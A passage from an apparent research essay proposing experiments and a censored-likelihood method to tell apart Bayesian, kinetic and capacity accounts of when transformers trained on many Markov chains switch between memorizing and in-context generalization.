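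Repeating the sweep at several widths would show whether width changes the curve's height, its slope or the position of its bend. The runs at each width have to reach the bend, because on a short, straight piece of the curve, a shift to the right looks the same as a shift down.

For Markov chains, the second MLP is the best layer to widen. Gibson and colleagues' simplified model suggests that this layer is the bottleneck, and widening the embeddings instead could give the network another way to generalize. The MLP's learning rate would have to fall as the layer got wider, so that faster learning would not be mistaken for an effect of extra capacity.

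### Whether samples or steps set the clock

In the Bayesian account, the number of sequences should determine when the network switches strategies, whereas in the kinetic account, the optimizer's progress should. Varying the batch size and the learning rate gives two ways to tell the accounts apart.

| Change | If the number of sequences sets the clock | If the optimizer's progress sets the clock |
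|---|---|---|
| Double the batch size | 500,000 steps | 1 million steps |
| Double the learning rate | 1 million steps | 500,000 steps |
| Double both | 500,000 steps | 500,000 steps |

Researchers often raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, as in the last row. This gives the same result under both accounts, so it can't distinguish them.

The Bayesian account makes these predictions only if its constant $g$ stays fixed per sequence. Wurgaft and colleagues say that $g$ absorbs the effects of batch size and sequence length, and they refit it for each configuration. Refitting $g$ would let their formula fit either column. A fair test would fit $g$ at one batch size and use it to predict the crossover at another.

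The capacity account makes no prediction about timing, but it predicts that $K_2$ stays the same when the learning rate changes. If doubling the learning rate raised the estimated limit from 7,000 to 10,000 chains, that limit would probably reflect slow learning instead of full storage.

The choice of optimizer could confound the test, because with Adam a larger batch may itself speed up memorization, as it did in Marion and Wu's diffusion experiments. Running the comparison with plain gradient descent as well would show whether that happens here. The changes should also be limited to a factor of two or four, since a very high learning rate can keep a network from settling into either strategy.

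### Slowing down one circuit

A stronger test would change only the speed of one strategy. Gibson and colleagues did this for the early race by slowing bigram inference, but they did not try it on the late switch.

For the late switch, one would slow the memorizing circuit after bigram inference had formed. The second MLP is again a good target, because retrieval relies on it to turn the task vector into probabilities, while the matching circuit runs mainly through the attention layers and the first MLP. With Adam, one would have to lower this MLP's learning rate instead of scaling its gradients, because Adam's step size hardly depends on gradient size.

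If the wait comes from memorization by this MLP, the kinetic account predicts that slowing the MLP will make the wait about ten times longer at every $K$, with the same slope. The Bayesian formula predicts no change unless one of its constants changes, because slowing the MLP does not change the losses of the ideal predictors or the lengths of their programs. The capacity account predicts the same $K_2$, even if the wait below it changes.

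A defender of the Bayesian account could reply that a network with a slow MLP is a different learner, for which memorizing is more difficult. The shape of the switch would then decide between the accounts. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $g$ fixed, a tenfold delay requires $\Delta S$ to be four times as large. If $\Delta S$ rises from 5 to 20, the interval in which the weight on memorizing goes from 10% to 90% should narrow from $0.38\,t^*$–$1.84\,t^*$ to $0.82\,t^*$–$1.19\,t^*$. If the slower MLP only rescales time, the curve should keep its shape when plotted against $t/t^*$.

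Gibson and colleagues' other intervention, supplying the chain's identity, could test the capacity account. If the bottleneck at $K_2$ is in the decoder, supplying the identity should speed up memorization but barely change $K_2$.

The experiment would need to identify the chains with fixed random vectors, because learned vectors give the network extra storage that grows with $K$. The original network learned a vector of 64 numbers for each chain, and a chain has only 90 free probabilities to store. With this extra storage, $K_2$ could rise a lot, or disappear, even if the decoder were the bottleneck.

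### Comparing the fits

Any sweep that reaches high $K$ will include runs that end before the network switches. These runs are censored, meaning we know only that $t^*$ is longer than the run. Leaving them out biases the slope downwards because it removes the slowest networks at high $K$, where the accounts differ most.

A likelihood can include them. Suppose a law predicts a crossover time $f(K)$, and that $\log t^*$ varies around $\log f(K)$ between runs along a bell curve with standard deviation $\delta$. Let $\phi$ be the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area under it to the left of a given point. The log likelihood is

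$$\ell = \sum_{\text{switched}}\log\left[\frac{1}{\delta}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\log t_i^*-\log f(K_i)}{\delta}\right)\right]+\sum_{\text{not switched}}\log\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\log T_i-\log f(K_i)}{\delta}\right)\right],$$

where $T_i$ is the length of run $i$. The second sum gives each censored run the probability that a switch would have come later than $T_i$.

For example, suppose a network has not switched after a million steps. One law predicts a switch at 500,000 steps and another at 4 million, and $\delta$ is 0.3. The probability of no switch by a million steps is about 1% under the first law and almost 100% under the second, so this one unfinished run favours the second law by nearly 100 to 1. Under the capacity law, runs with more than $K_2$ tasks never switch, so each censored run above $K_2$ has a probability of 1, and a single switch above $K_2$ would rule out that value of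 $K_2$.

Some networks near $K_1$ never learn bigram inference, so they have no late switch whose time could be measured, and counting them as censored would be wrong. Starting the sweep well above $K_1$ is safer than removing individual runs after seeing their results.

The laws also differ in their number of free parameters. Excluding $\delta$, the kinetic law has one if $\nu$ comes from a separate experiment, the Bayesian law has three, and the capacity law has at least four, including its offset. The Akaike information criterion corrects for this difference by subtracting 1 from the log likelihood for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion, which has no special connection to the Bayesian account, subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of runs per parameter, or about 1.7 for 32 runs.

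Both penalties are small next to the evidence from one decisive run, and they do not count some of the flexibility, such as the choice to multiply the generalizing program's size by five, as Wurgaft and colleagues did in three configurations. They also treat 32 runs as 32 independent pieces of evidence, but four runs at the same $K$ provide only one point on the curve. In the waiting-time fit by Gibson and colleagues, the four networks at each $K$ trained on the same chains, so the spread among their results does not include the variation between sets of chains. More values of $K$, each with fewer runs and new chains, would show more about the shape of the curve.

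The best way to guard against a flexible formula is to test it on larger values of $K$ than those used to fit it. Wurgaft and colleagues held out points from within the grid. One could instead fit every law to runs with up to 1,000 tasks, publish the predictions, and only then train networks on 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tasks. The likelihood above can score these predictions whether or not the new runs switch.

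Such a test might need only a few runs. If $\delta$ is 0.3 and the laws' parameters are known, separating the kinetic and capacity predictions by two standard errors takes about 25 runs at $K = 2{,}000$ tasks but only about two at $K = 4{,}000$. Each run at 4,000 tasks would have to be up to three times as long, but the larger $K$ would still require much less training in total.
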